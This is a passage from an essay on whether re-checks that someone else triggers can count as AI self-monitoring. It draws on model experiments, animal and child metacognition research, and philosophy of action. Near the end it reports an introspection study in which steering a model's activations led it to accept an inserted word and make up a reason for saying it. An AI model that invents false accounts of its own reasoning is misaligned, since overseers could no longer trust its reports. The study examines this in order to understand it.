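| User's message, before → after | 79.7 → 67.8 | 65.2 → 55.6 | 18.1 → 29.5 |

*Errors that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct corrected before and after fine-tuning, in per cent, from Tsui.*

The model got worse at correcting the user's errors on two of the three sets (bottom row), which makes its blind spot on those sets look smaller than it otherwise would. If the model had kept its 65.2% on the word problems, its blind spot on them would be 0.44 instead of 0.35. But the increases in the top row are large and don't depend on the blind-spot ratio.

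Over 98% of the traces weren't about mathematics, because the long mathematical ones exceeded the length limit, so the model probably learned little mathematics from them. It seems to have learned a general habit of going back over its work, which carried over to mathematical problems. Tsui also reports that the passages with corrections account for a large share of the improvement.

The fine-tuned model starts many re-checks that previously required an outside word, so it now meets the strict form of the self-initiation condition where it used to fail. This may be the main change, and the model may be no better than before at telling a right solution from a wrong one. Tsui's test includes no correct solutions, so it can't show whether training made the model re-check more selectively or simply made it re-check everything.

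DeepSeek's distilled models, trained on about 600,000 traces, show a similar change on a larger scale. Tsui tested two Llama-based versions, and their blind spots were on average 84.1% smaller than those of comparable Llama models. On both the word problems and the competition problems, the larger version, with 70 billion parameters, corrected errors in its own turn slightly more often than errors in the user's message.

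### Learning when to use a skill

If training mainly teaches a model when to check, a model without that training should already be able to do much of the reasoning when prompted at the right moments. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* by having a reasoning model direct the base model it was trained from.

They first sorted the sentences in the reasoning model's working into 5 to 15 kinds by their activation patterns, to capture basic operations such as verifying a result, backtracking or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they then looked for a vector that would make the base model perform the same operation when added to the base model's activations. In the combined system, the base model writes the text. Wherever the two models would choose different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations determine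 which vector to apply.

They measured success by how much of the gap in accuracy the combination closes:

recovery = (combined − base) / (reasoning − base).

In one pair of 32-billion-parameter models, the base model solved 69.5% of GSM8K problems, the reasoning model solved 97.2%, and the combination solved 95.5%, recovering about 94% of the gap. On MATH500, the combination recovered about 60% of the gap for the same pair.

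The result depended on how the reasoning model had been trained. In the four pairs whose reasoning model had learned from its own attempts, by reinforcement learning, Venhoff and colleagues recovered about 76% of the gap on average while steering only around 5 to 12% of the tokens. In the four pairs with a distilled model, which had learned by imitating a stronger model's output, they recovered only 11% on average. They recovered about 20% with QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training.

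Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while imitation also teaches new ones. They acknowledge that recovery may instead have been low in distilled models because their method failed to find the right vectors. But their explanation fits the results of Ward and colleagues, whose base Llama model already had the direction for backtracking but didn't backtrack when they applied it.

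This complicates the interpretation of Tsui's fine-tuning, which also worked by imitation. The 5,306 traces may have taught Llama a new way of correcting itself, but that can't be the whole explanation, because even before any fine-tuning the same model corrected some errors when prompted with "Wait". The training may have both given the model a habit of starting to correct itself and improved how it did so.

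The combined system also shows how much a well-timed trigger can achieve. When Venhoff and colleagues steered at random positions instead of those where the models disagreed, recovery fell from about 77% to 28% for the 32B pair, and for a 1.5B pair the combination did worse than the base model alone. The trigger here is a trained reasoning model that follows every step, so it can pass on much more information than the "Wait" used in budget forcing. The base model's success with that help is good evidence that it has unused skill, but does little to show that a trigger that doesn't follow the reasoning would bring it out.

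### Mistakes the model really made

Planted mistakes are imperfect evidence of unused ability because they often appear in problems the model could have solved. A model's own mistakes tend to occur where it lacks the knowledge or skill to do better. To examine this, Tsui collected errors made by three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and showed each model its own errors in the user's message. The models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the type of question.

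Since the models had left these errors standing, the ones they corrected are cases of knowledge they had but didn't use. Tsui treats the percentages as a lower bound, because a model might also fail to use its knowledge when the error is in the user's message. Still, the same kind of test with planted mistakes in word problems gave an average of 88.1%. Differences in difficulty explain some of this contrast. When Tsui removed the two hardest sources of problems from one collection, the rates rose to between 10.5% and 12.5%, which still left about seven in eight errors uncorrected.

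So the average blind spot of 64.5% is not the share of a model's mistakes that it could have caught, as Tsui also cautions. The evidence suggests that models of this size could have caught a minority of the errors they make in practice. Forced second passes can fix more than this, and fixed about 22% of Llama's wrong answers in d'Aliberti and Ribeiro's experiment. But those fixes include problems that the model solves on only some attempts, where another try can succeed even if the model never notices the error.

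### Recognising a bad line of thought without leaving it

Reasoning models seem to have largely overcome the blind spot, but they can still fail to act on problems they are able to recognise. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested recognition and recovery separately in distilled R1 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It used four kinds of unhelpful reasoning: empty rambling, reasoning about an unrelated question, reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question, and a wrong solution to the right question.

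Yang and colleagues first showed the models these passages and asked whether each one helped answer the question. The larger models recognised reasoning about an unrelated question almost perfectly, but all the models were poor at recognising wrong solutions. The researchers then inserted the same passages into the models' own reasoning and let them continue. Accuracy fell for all four kinds of passage, by as much as 92% of its normal level. Reasoning about an unrelated question caused some of the largest drops, although it was easy to recognise. When only the first tenth of such a passage was inserted, the smallest model did 1.3 times as well as the largest.

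Yang and colleagues read 30 runs in which the 70B model had failed to recover from the start of an unrelated passage. In 29 of them, the model re-examined its work at least once without a prompt, so lack of a trigger doesn't explain these failures. But the model only checked steps within the unrelated problem, and never checked whether this was the problem it was supposed to solve. When it did recover, it was usually because a re-check had gone back to the original question.

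Adding "But wait, let me think again" at the end of the inserted passage raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points for wrong solutions and for complete passages about an altered question, but at most to about half the level the models reached without the inserted text. In the other cases, it added 2 to 13 points. Yang and colleagues also added an instruction to the question telling the model to spot and correct its mistakes, which helped less, changing accuracy by between −5 and +2 points.

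The trigger helped more with wrong solutions, which all the models recognised poorly, than with reasoning about unrelated questions, which the larger models recognised almost perfectly. This doesn't fit well with the idea that the trigger simply activates an ability to recognise errors. If it did, it should have helped more where that ability was stronger, and reasoning about unrelated questions left plenty of room for it to help. Perhaps the trigger mainly prompts the model to try the current problem again, which would help when the model is working on the right problem but not when it is solving a different one.

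The recognition test also gave the models more help than the phrase "But wait" did. For unrelated reasoning, Yang and colleagues asked whether the passage had solved the given question or a different one, which specified exactly what to check. "But wait" prompts the model to look again without specifying what to look for. That may also be why reasoning models do well on Tsui's test, where the planted mistakes are in solutions to the right problem and rechecking the steps is often enough to find them.

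### Children and patients who need a prompt

People, too, sometimes fail to use a skill until someone prompts them. In the 1960s, John Flavell and his colleagues found that older children asked to remember a series of pictures over a short delay often repeated the names to themselves, while younger ones seldom did. In *Spontaneous and Induced Verbal Rehearsal in a Recall Task* (1967), Keeney, Cannizzo and Flavell told children who hadn't rehearsed to whisper the names. The children did this easily, and their recall rose to about the level of those who rehearsed unprompted, but many stopped once whispering was optional.

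Flavell called this a production deficiency, meaning that the child can use the strategy and benefits from it, but doesn't use it without a prompt. Psychologists contrast it with a mediation deficiency, in which the strategy doesn't help even when the child uses it. The models in Tsui's test resemble children with a production deficiency, since they can correct the errors but rarely start to do so unprompted. The 70B model that kept checking its work on the wrong problem is closer to a case of mediation deficiency.

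The comparison with children is imperfect in a few ways. The experimenters told the children which strategy to use, but "Wait" names no strategy, and when Yang and colleagues gave their models an explicit instruction, it made almost no difference. Repeating the names of pictures is also unlikely to make a child forget them, whereas a re-check can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Finally, a child who benefits from rehearsing may remember that it helped and try it again later, but an inserted "Wait" has no lasting effect on a model unless someone trains it further.

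Research on brain injury offers a closer match to a trigger that doesn't mention the task. In *Rehabilitation of Executive Dysfunction Following Brain Injury* (2007), Fish, Evans and colleagues asked people with brain injuries to make phone calls at set times. They first taught the participants to connect the word "STOP" with pausing and reviewing what they intended to do. On some days, they sent text messages that contained the word but didn't mention the calls. Participants kept to the call schedule better on those days.

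The cue worked because the participants had learned what to do when they saw it. "Wait" may likewise work because many corrections follow such words in a model's training text. But the patients had already formed an intention to phone, and the message reminded them of it. Nothing in these experiments suggests that a model about to finish an answer has forgotten an intention to check it. The model may have only the ability to check, and a tendency to do so when the preceding text makes a check likely to come next.

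## Why might self-monitoring have to start from within?

A model that can find its errors but rarely looks for them unless prompted seems to lack part of what a monitor needs. There are four arguments that it therefore doesn't monitor itself, based on what monitors are for, how a system decides to start a check, what we can infer from a prompted check, and what makes an evaluation the agent's own. They give good reason to think that self-started checks are more useful and often more informative than prompted ones, but they don't establish that a prompted check isn't self-monitoring.

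### Errors that nobody has noticed

The argument from function is that a system needs a monitor to catch mistakes that nobody else notices, and a monitor that runs only when someone asks will miss them. Similarly, a smoke alarm that sounded only when someone pressed the test button would pass every test but never warn anyone of a fire.

Suppose two systems, A and B, each answer 1,000 questions and get 200 wrong. When asked to check their answers, both correct 60% of the wrong ones and change 5% of the right ones to wrong ones. A also checks 100 of its wrong answers and 40 of its right ones without being asked, while B checks only when asked.

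| Situation | Checks | Corrected | Spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B, asked about every answer | 1,000 | 120 | 40 | 120 |
| A, with nobody asking | 140 | 60 | 2 | 142 |
| B, with nobody asking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 |

A test that always prompts a re-check would show no difference between A and B. In ordinary use, B would leave about 40% more errors than A. The non-reasoning models that Tsui tested were closer to B, since without a trigger they failed to correct most of the errors planted in their own turn.

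This supports the capacity form of the self-initiation condition, which requires that a system be able to start some checks, but not the strict form, which counts a check only if the system started it. If someone asks A about an answer it would not have checked on its own, and A finds the mistake, the check has served the purpose of monitoring even though A didn't start it.

Even the capacity form has less support than it seems to. Someone who asks for a check because they suspect a mistake has already noticed something. A program that adds "Wait" to every answer doesn't depend on anyone's suspicion, so it can lead the model to find errors that nobody had spotted. With such a program, B would be left with 120 errors, fewer than A makes on its own.

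A gains efficiency by starting its own checks. It removes a net 58 errors with 140 checks, whereas checking every answer removes a net 80 with 1,000. If checks spoiled 15% of right answers instead of 5%, checking every answer would correct 120 and spoil 120, for no net gain, while A would still remove a net 54 errors.

### Deciding when to check

A does well because most of the answers it checks are wrong, so something in A must distinguish those answers from the rest. This leads to the argument from the division of labour, in which starting a check is itself a decision that should depend on information about one's own state.

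Let π be the probability that an answer is wrong, given what the system can detect about its own work. Let a be the fix rate, b the break rate and c the cost of a check, as a fraction of the value of a right answer. A check is worth making when

πa − (1 − π)b > c, or π > (b + c)/(a + b).

In the example, a is 0.6 and b is 0.05. If a check is worthwhile only when it adds more than a tenth of a right answer on average, π must be above 0.15/0.65, or about 23%. Only 20% of all the answers are wrong, so checking every answer would add 80 right answers, when it would have to add more than 100 to be worthwhile. Of the answers that A chooses to check, 71% are wrong, and checking them adds 58 right answers, well above the 14 needed.

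In Nelson and Narens's terms, A's monitoring informs its control. An unconditional trigger makes monitoring unnecessary for starting a re-check. Under budget forcing, a model may still evaluate its answer after "Wait" is added, but the word is added whether or not the model has evaluated anything.

This argument supports the regulation form, which requires the system to steer and stop the check, no matter who started it. Like the decision to start, the decisions about whether to continue, what to examine and when to stop depend on information about the system's own state. A system that controls everything except the start can still use that information for these later decisions.

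The argument also counts against treating a self-started check as sufficient for self-monitoring. A model that had learned to write "Wait" after every answer would start all its own checks, but it would need no more information about its errors than a program that inserts the word. Tsui's results don't settle whether the fine-tuned Llama starts its checks this way.

### Learning to respond to a cue

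According to the argument from evidence, a system that checks its work after a certain cue may simply have learned to respond to the cue that way. A model's corrections after "Wait" could be such a habit.

Psychologists face the same difficulty with animals, which can't report what they know. In many experiments, an animal can decline a question for a smaller reward or an easier next trial. Langland-Hassan's *Unwitting Self-Awareness?* describes the standard objection using a task in which the animal has to touch the longest of nine lines. The animal may have learned to decline whenever the two longest lines are nearly equal, so it could be responding to the lines rather than to its own uncertainty. To test this, researchers switch to new kinds of stimuli and see whether the animal immediately declines the hard ones too.

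In *Do apes and children know what they have seen?*, Call and Carpenter (2001) instead skipped the training and tested whether animals look for missing information unprompted. They placed two opaque tubes on a platform out of an ape's reach, hid a piece of orange in one, and pushed the platform forward so that the ape could choose a tube by touching it. The ape got the food only if it chose correctly. On some trials it watched the experimenter hide the food, and on others a screen blocked its view. Behind the screen, the experimenter reached into both tubes so that sounds and movements wouldn't reveal the location.

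The apes had to bend down to look into a tube, and nobody taught them to do this in the experiment. Three chimpanzees and three orangutans each completed 128 trials. Call and Carpenter then gave a three-tube version to 11 chimpanzees, three of them from the first experiment. Twelve children aged about two and a half played the same version for stickers or small toys.

| Group | Correct, hiding seen | Correct, hiding unseen, looked | Correct, hiding unseen, didn't look | Looked on first unseen trial |
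|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apes, two tubes | 100 | 82.9 | 45.1 | 5 of 6 |
| Chimpanzees, three tubes | 97.2 | 81.6 | 45.8 | 4 of 11 |
| Children, three tubes | 97.4 | 97.3 | 30.2 | 7 of 12 |

*Correct choices in per cent, from Call and Carpenter. Guessing would give 50% with two tubes and 33% with three. In the two-tube version, some tubes had a barrier inside, so looking didn't always reveal the food.*

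All three groups looked more often when they hadn't seen the hiding. The last column is especially important for the argument from evidence because it shows the first unseen trial, before the experiment had rewarded anyone for looking. But individuals differed a lot. Three chimpanzees and two children never looked on any unseen trial, and two other chimpanzees first looked on their 17th and 25th unseen trials.

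Call and Carpenter acknowledge that their subjects may have learned when to look, during the experiment or before it, possibly using the screen as a cue. They also note that subjects might keep track of what they have seen without representing what they know. But some apes went beyond what they had seen. After finding the first of two tubes empty, apes chose the other without looking into it 26.8% of the time. With three tubes, after finding two empty, chimpanzees chose the third without looking into it in 13.9% of cases, and children in 4.6%.

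The apes also looked more often when they had to wait. On half the two-tube trials, the experimenter waited five seconds before pushing the platform forward, and the apes' success when they hadn't seen the hiding rose from 66.7% to 80.6%. Call and Carpenter think the wait helped because the apes didn't have to stop themselves from grabbing a tube. Blocking a model's end-of-thinking marker similarly prevents an immediate answer.

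The delay doesn't undermine the evidence, because the experimenter used it whether or not the ape had seen the hiding. It may explain why apes looked more overall, but it doesn't explain why they looked more when they lacked the information. A good test of self-monitoring can therefore include an outside influence that stays the same across conditions.

### One trial per monkey

Giving each animal a single trial rules out learning during the experiment. *Spontaneous Metacognition in Rhesus Monkeys* (Rosati and Santos, 2016) did this with 120 free-ranging monkeys. The experimenter tapped two tubes together to show that they were empty, then laid them on the ground in a V. She appeared to put a fake fruit into the far end of one, in full view or behind a screen, and walked away. A monkey could look into both tubes from the gap at the point of the V.

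According to Scientific American's *Monkeys Can Think about Thinking, Too*, 27 of the 30 monkeys whose view the screen had blocked looked into the gap first, compared with 13 of those that had watched. The blocked group also took a few seconds longer to begin. To check whether monkeys simply like to approach the middle, Rosati and Santos tested others with a single tube, where the contents couldn't be seen from the middle. Fewer than a third of these monkeys went to the middle.

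One trial gives the monkeys no time to learn the task, but free-ranging monkeys have looked for food all their lives. They may already have learned to look into openings when they haven't seen where the food is. A single look is also weak evidence that an animal lacks information, because 13 monkeys that had watched still went to the gap.

### Could it be simple search?

The animals may also look into tubes without evaluating what they know. *The Information-Seeking Paradigm* (Marsh, 2019) gives several explanations of this kind. An animal that hasn't located food may simply search until it does, or it may enjoy the sight of food. A third possibility is response competition, in which an animal that saw the food being hidden feels a strong urge to reach for the right tube, while one that didn't has no such urge and looks around instead.

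Simple search explains the basic result well, but some of the details less well. An animal that searches until it sees food shouldn't choose an unseen tube because the others are empty. It also shouldn't look when it already knows where the food is, yet *Do apes know that they could be wrong* (Call, 2010) found that apes that had watched the hiding were more likely to check first when the stakes were high. This also counts against response competition, since better food should strengthen the urge to reach. However, the apes might have looked more often because better food is more pleasant to look at.

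*Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) describes a stronger test, in which looking is made harder. Apes and Japanese macaques then looked less when they already knew where the food was, but kept looking when they didn't. Capuchin monkeys looked less in both cases. In *Flexible information-seeking in chimpanzees*, Rosati, Felsche and colleagues instead varied the missing information. The chimpanzees did equally well at looking to find out where a reward was and what it was. If looking were only a search for food, they should have looked more readily to find out where it was. However, all 12 chimpanzees in this test had already looked readily in an earlier one.

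Subias and colleagues don't consider the rhesus experiment strong evidence of metacognition on its own, because it didn't control for response competition. Selective looking might also be a simple response to uncertainty. *Peek a boo! Information seeking about food and functionality in capuchin monkeys* (2025) suggests that an animal searching in a way suited to the particular information it lacked would be stronger evidence.

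Response competition could easily happen in a language model too. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so "Wait" can become more probable just because other continuations have become less probable, even if nothing in the model has detected an error. An unprompted "Wait" is therefore not necessarily good evidence of self-monitoring.

Requiring checks to be self-initiated has some merit as a rule about evidence, because when a cue precedes a check, the cue may explain it. But a better rule is to ask whether checking varies with the system's own state while the cues stay the same. A forced check can pass this test, and a self-initiated one can fail it. For example, a forced check would pass if adding the same "Wait" led a model to revise its wrong answers much more often than its right ones, and if that difference was larger than the one produced by a neutral string.

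### Evaluation as part of a mental action

According to the argument from agency, self-monitoring has to be part of something the agent is already doing. A soldier who inspects his rifle on command is carrying out the sergeant's inspection, and one might say a model that re-checks after "Wait" is likewise carrying out someone else's check.

In the philosopher Joëlle Proust's account of metacognition, evaluation is part of mental action. *How does metacognition work?* discusses a person who feels that she knows a name but can't yet retrieve it. Trying to remember the name is a mental action, and as she tries, she gets a sense of whether she will succeed.

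Proust argues that a person's sense of whether she knows something comes from the act of searching her memory, not from inspecting its contents. It draws on features of the brain's activity during the search, such as how quickly it begins, how intense it is and how coherent it stays. The brain has learned from past attempts how these features relate to success, and it uses them to produce a feeling of knowing or not knowing, which helps determine what she does next. As Langland-Hassan explains, Proust doesn't think this requires any concept of a mind, so an animal could do it too.

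Her account requires the agent to carry out the evaluation. She calls metacognition activity-dependent because the information it needs is available only in the activity being evaluated. Someone else can ask the person whether she'll remember the name, but only her own attempt to remember it can produce the feeling. The account doesn't require the person to have thought of the question herself.

Proust comes closer to addressing whether self-monitoring must be self-initiated in her replies to a reader, where she writes that metacognition is defined by its function, not its control structure. She counts squinting as a sign of metacognitive monitoring because it is a way of trying to see better, but excludes the narrowing of the pupil in bright light because its function is to protect the eye. Neither needs a request, so starting unprompted can't be what distinguishes them.

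She does exclude some responses to cues. A person can learn to switch on the light when it gets dark without assessing how well she can see. A re-check is similar if "Wait" only makes a model produce another answer. But if the word leads the model to assess its earlier work, her account doesn't rule out the re-check just because the prompt came from outside.

Activity-dependence creates a problem for some forced re-checks. Under budget forcing, the model can still draw on the activations from its earlier working. But in d'Aliberti and Ribeiro's second pass, the model may not have seen its first answer. If it didn't, it had no earlier activity to evaluate, so the second pass wasn't metacognition in Proust's sense, even if it gave a better answer.

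So the argument from agency, at least in Proust's version, supports the regulation form. The agent has to do the evaluating and use the result to guide its activity. A program that keeps blocking the end-of-thinking marker interferes with that guidance much more than one that inserts a single "Wait".

Some philosophers think Proust's definition is too broad. Langland-Hassan warns that if a process counted as metacognitive whenever it monitored and calibrated another, swatting a fly would count, because the brain constantly predicts and corrects the movement. Requiring the check to be self-initiated wouldn't rule this out, since those corrections also begin without anyone asking for them.

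### Usefulness, evidence or definition

The argument from function, if sound, shows only what makes self-monitoring useful. A system that never checks unprompted is a poor monitor where nobody else starts the checks, but it may still monitor itself where somebody does. The argument from evidence concerns what observers can infer, and a prompted check may be self-monitoring even when observers can't tell.

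Only the other two arguments concern what self-monitoring is. According to the division-of-labour argument, a system that decides when to check does more of its own monitoring, because it uses information about its own state that a system with a fixed trigger doesn't need. Self-monitoring is then a matter of degree. On Proust's account of agency, an evaluation is the system's own if the system carries it out and uses it to guide what it is doing. Neither argument requires the system to start the check itself, so a defender of the strict form would still have to explain why an otherwise identical evaluation isn't self-monitoring when someone else prompts it.

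## Can a check that someone else starts still be self-monitoring?

A check that someone else starts can still be self-monitoring, provided the system does the evaluating and can use the result. Psychologists routinely start the checks they study and still describe them as self-monitoring. Harry Frankfurt's account of action, the way a language model computes its next token, and the fact that every trigger has outside causes also count against a strict requirement that self-monitoring be self-initiated. These arguments remove an objection to counting forced re-checks as self-monitoring, but they don't show that any particular re-check evaluates anything.

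### Asking people how sure they are

In a typical experiment on metacognition, people learn word pairs or answer questions, and the experimenter asks how confident they are. Jordano and Touron (2018), in *How often are thoughts metacognitive?*, point out that such experiments measure how accurately people monitor themselves but not how often they do it unprompted, a question researchers have largely neglected. Most of the evidence on human self-monitoring comes from these prompted checks, and it is hard to believe that they don't count as self-monitoring, because the experimenter supplies only the question. When people can't recall an answer, they can still predict fairly well whether they would recognise it, and they can't get that information from the question.

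Defenders of the condition can reply that the same people also monitor themselves when nobody asks. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Wu and Was (2025) looked for such monitoring by asking students for decisions instead of judgements. The students saw each Swahili word with its English translation, such as *dunia* and "world", for eight seconds. After an addition problem, which kept them from rehearsing the pair, they chose between "Study Again" and "Next". The choice gave students a reason to try to recall the pair but didn't require it.

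In the first experiment, 35 of the 39 students chose "Next" at least once, and 25 of those 35 reported trying to recall the pair first. Those 25 took longer to choose, averaging 1.3 seconds against 0.8 for the rest.

In two more experiments with 74 students each, Wu and Was compared this choice with a direct question about whether the student remembered the pair. Choosing "Study Again" no longer gave students extra study time, so their later recall shows how well each response matched their memory.

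| Experiment | Said they remembered / didn't remember | Chose "Next" / "Study Again" |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 26 / 7 | 23 / 13 |
| Third | 42 / 17 | 40 / 21 |

*Pairs later recalled, in per cent, from Wu and Was.*

Students recalled fewer of the pairs they chose to see again than of the pairs they passed over, so their choices reflected some evaluation of their memory, or at least of how hard each pair was. The direct question separated the pairs more sharply, with gaps of 19 and 25 points, compared with 10 and 19 for the choices. Students also took longer to answer it, and Wu and Was infer that people check their memory less often or less thoroughly when nobody asks them to. The prompted checks in these experiments were, if anything, better than the unprompted ones, which is a problem for the view that only unprompted checks count.

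The third experiment also had a condition with no question, and 74% of the students said afterwards that they had gone back over earlier pairs in that condition too. This is limited evidence of unprompted monitoring, because each student went through all three conditions in random order, and about two thirds had already faced one of the questions before reaching this condition. Some may have been rehearsing the words without evaluating anything. Wu and Was also acknowledge that students may have taken even the choice between "Study Again" and "Next" as a request to assess their memory.

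*Unraveling the reciprocal effects and micro-development of metacognitive monitoring strategies* (Händel, Nett and colleagues, 2025) compared unprompted and prompted judgements in the same people. In the week before an exam, 273 students filled in a diary on up to five consecutive days. Each day, they rated how strongly they had experienced certain moments while studying, such as suddenly realising they still didn't understand something. They then took a test with 32 true-or-false decisions and judged whether each answer was right.

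If the same ability produced both prompted and unprompted judgements, students who reported more unprompted judgements should have rated their answers more accurately when prompted. Only three of the ten correlations were statistically significant, and the largest was 0.24. Händel and colleagues conclude that researchers should distinguish the two kinds of judgement, and that prompted judgements may not reflect how students naturally monitor themselves.

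Someone who thinks self-monitoring must be self-initiated could welcome that conclusion, but the comparison is uneven. The diary recorded how strongly students experienced their unprompted judgements, not whether those judgements were correct. A student who understands the material also has few failures of understanding to notice, however well she monitors herself.

The prompted measure also has a weakness, since it barely separated right answers from wrong ones. On the first day, students on average rated as right 76% of their right answers and about 74% of their wrong ones. This isn't surprising with true-or-false questions, because a student who thinks an answer is probably wrong can switch to the other one before rating it. Weak correlations between two measures with these weaknesses are little evidence that prompted judgements aren't monitoring.

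People also monitor themselves unasked, but this supports the capacity form at most, and it's unclear how broad the capacity has to be. Jordano and Touron describe less successful fifth-grade pupils who could tell hard texts from easy ones and adjust their study time when prompted, but otherwise studied both equally. If the capacity has to cover the task at hand, these pupils weren't monitoring themselves even when they correctly picked out the hard texts, which seems wrong.

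If an unprompted check on any task is enough, the pupils easily meet the requirement, but so do non-reasoning models such as those Tsui tested, which corrected some planted errors without a trigger. The capacity form of the requirement then excludes almost nothing. It seems better to treat the capacity to start a check as part of what makes someone a good self-monitor, and to judge each check by what happens during it.

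### A driver coasting downhill

Philosophers disagree on a similar question about bodily movement. In *The Problem of Action* (1978), Frankfurt asked what distinguishes the things an agent does from those that merely happen to him. Tripping and falling down the stairs isn't an action, but throwing oneself down them to get sympathy is, even if the two falls look alike. The standard answer is that a movement is an action if the agent's beliefs and desires caused it in the right way. Frankfurt looked instead at what happens during the movement.

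In Carter's summary of Frankfurt's account, a movement is purposive when adjustments to its course compensate for forces that would otherwise interfere with it. To be an action, it must also be guided by the agent. The widening of the pupil in dim light is purposive, but it isn't an action because the person doesn't guide it. Frankfurt's best-known example is a driver whose car is coasting downhill under gravity alone. The driver may never intervene, because he is satisfied with the car's speed and direction. In Frankfurt's view he is still guiding the car, because he is ready and able to intervene.

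In Frankfurt's example, a driver coasting downhill guides the car without powering it, and he would still be guiding it if someone else had released the handbrake. By the same reasoning, a check can belong to a model that didn't start it, as long as the model keeps the check on course. Frankfurt was writing about bodily movement, but Buehler's *Guidance of Visual Attention* applies his question to attention, which is closer to checking an answer. A loud noise may draw someone's eyes to the window, but she can then guide her attention by searching for the source or turning back to her book.

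This favours the regulation form, because guidance concerns how a check proceeds and when it ends. It also suggests disturbing a re-check halfway through to test whether the model recovers. Results from existing runs are mixed. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes returned to its subject after experimenters had steered it off topic. On the triangle problem, the distilled 1.5B model wrote that its new value conflicted with an earlier one, but adopted the new value anyway. The distilled 70B model checked step after step of an unrelated problem without returning to the one it was supposed to solve. An inserted "Wait" started the triangle re-check, while the distilled 70B model began its re-checks unprompted, but the re-checks were badly guided in both cases.

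One objection is that guidance is just causation, since a guided movement may simply be one that a certain mechanism keeps causing throughout. The example of the coasting driver is meant to answer this, because he can guide the car without causing any of its movement. But even if the objection is right, it doesn't support the self-initiation condition, because a mechanism can keep a movement going without having started it.

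A more troubling objection is that Frankfurt's account requires guidance by the agent, not just by some part of the agent. A person's pupils adjust without her guidance, but a language model has no clear equivalent of the distinction between a person and her pupils. One could therefore argue that all of a model's adjustments are like those of the pupils. If so, the model doesn't guide the re-checks it begins unprompted either, so this objection doesn't support the strict form.

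*The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) reviews later versions of the theory, which philosophers developed to cover passive, automatic and habitual actions, and finds them problematic. It prefers another of Frankfurt's claims, that actions and mere movements are inherently different. If that is right, one would have to show both that a model adjusts its re-checks and that the re-checks are the right kind of event.

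Di Nucci argues that an example Frankfurt gave in 1969 no longer works if acting requires guidance, as it does on Frankfurt's own guidance account. In the example, someone stands ready to force a person's choice but never has to, because the person makes that choice unaided. Frankfurt held that the person is responsible even though he couldn't have done otherwise.

Budget forcing can produce the same situation. Suppose a program blocks any ending before 1,000 tokens, and the model stops at 1,500. The program never intervenes, so the text is the same as it would have been without it. But the model couldn't have stopped at 500, so if guidance requires the ability to intervene, the model's control over stopping was incomplete.

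### The same word, sampled or inserted

The way language models work provides an argument that has no parallel in people. Because a standard model's next-token probabilities depend only on the preceding text, a sampled "Wait" and an inserted one in the same place lead to the same continuations with the same probabilities. Let h be the text before the word, including the question and the working so far, and let r(h) be the chance that the continuation ends in a right answer. Then

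P(right | h, "Wait" sampled) = P(right | h, "Wait" inserted) = r(h).

Self-started and forced re-checks can still differ on average, because they occur after different texts. Let S(h) be the share of self-started re-checks that follow text h, and F(h) the share of forced ones. The difference in average accuracy is then

Σ [S(h) − F(h)] r(h),

summed over all texts. If S and F are the same, the difference is zero. Any difference must therefore come from where the word appears.

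This can produce large differences between re-checks that work equally well. Suppose a re-check ends in a correct answer 30% of the time if the work so far is faulty and 95% of the time if it is sound. If three quarters of a model's own re-checks follow faulty work, 46% of them will end in a correct answer. If a program forces a re-check on every answer and only a quarter of the answers are faulty, 79% will. The forced re-checks look better even though the same word after the same text has the same effect in both cases.

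The result holds only if the inserted word has the same tokens as the sampled one, which a stray space or line break can change. The program also must not intervene again, so a run in which it blocks several more endings doesn't qualify. The surrounding text must match too. The cue that d'Aliberti and Ribeiro added came after a complete answer, whereas a model's own "Wait" might come in the middle of its working.

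An uncomfortable consequence of the strict form is that whether a re-check can count as self-monitoring may depend on a random number that never enters the model. Suppose that after some text the model gives "Wait" a probability of 0.3. In one run, the decoding program draws a random number that happens to select the word. In another, the program inserts the word without consulting the probabilities. The model's activations up to that point are identical in both runs, and so are the chances of everything that follows. Yet on the strict form, the re-check may be self-monitoring in the first run but can't be in the second.

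A defender can answer that history sometimes matters even when nothing else differs. A perfect forgery, for example, isn't a banknote. But a banknote's origin matters because money works only if someone controls who issues it. The strict form needs a comparable explanation of why it matters who starts a check.

In the example, the model's tendency to check is the same in both runs, a probability of 0.3. This counts against the idea that a sampled "Wait" expresses the model's own tendency while an inserted one doesn't. The model in the second run is like someone who was already quite likely to go over a sum again when a colleague told her to.

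In a typical case of budget forcing, the model may have given "Wait" a probability of one in a thousand, so it had almost no tendency to write the word. Most self-started re-checks differ in this respect. But the difference lies in the model's state before the word appears, and it would be just as great if the program had happened to sample "Wait" despite its low probability.

### Can a model tell that it didn't write the word?

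The model's earlier activations contain information about which token it was about to produce, and later steps can draw on them. If the model had given "Wait" a very low probability, it could in principle register that the word was unexpected. Suppose a program inserts "Wait" at a share π of the points where a model is about to finish, and at the remaining points the model would write it with probability p. When the word appears, the chance that the program inserted it is

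π / (π + (1 − π)p).

If π is 1%, the probability that a word was inserted is 91% if the model would have written it one time in a thousand, but only 3% if the model would have written it with probability 0.3. An improbable "Wait" is therefore good evidence of interference. The continuations are still identical, because an equally improbable word that the program had sampled would look just as much like an insertion.

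In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey tested whether models use such information. He showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but replaced the model's reply with a random word, such as "bread". He then asked whether the model had meant to say that or it was an accident. Models typically answered that it was an accident.

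A model could arrive at that answer by rereading the sentence and working out that "bread" was an unlikely response, or by consulting its earlier activations, which hold something like a record of what it was going to say. To find out which, Lindsey repeated the test but altered the model's activations at points before the inserted word, adding a pattern that represents bread. The model now tended to accept the word as intended, and it made up a reason for having thought of it. In the "bread" example, the reason was so strained that the model then withdrew it.

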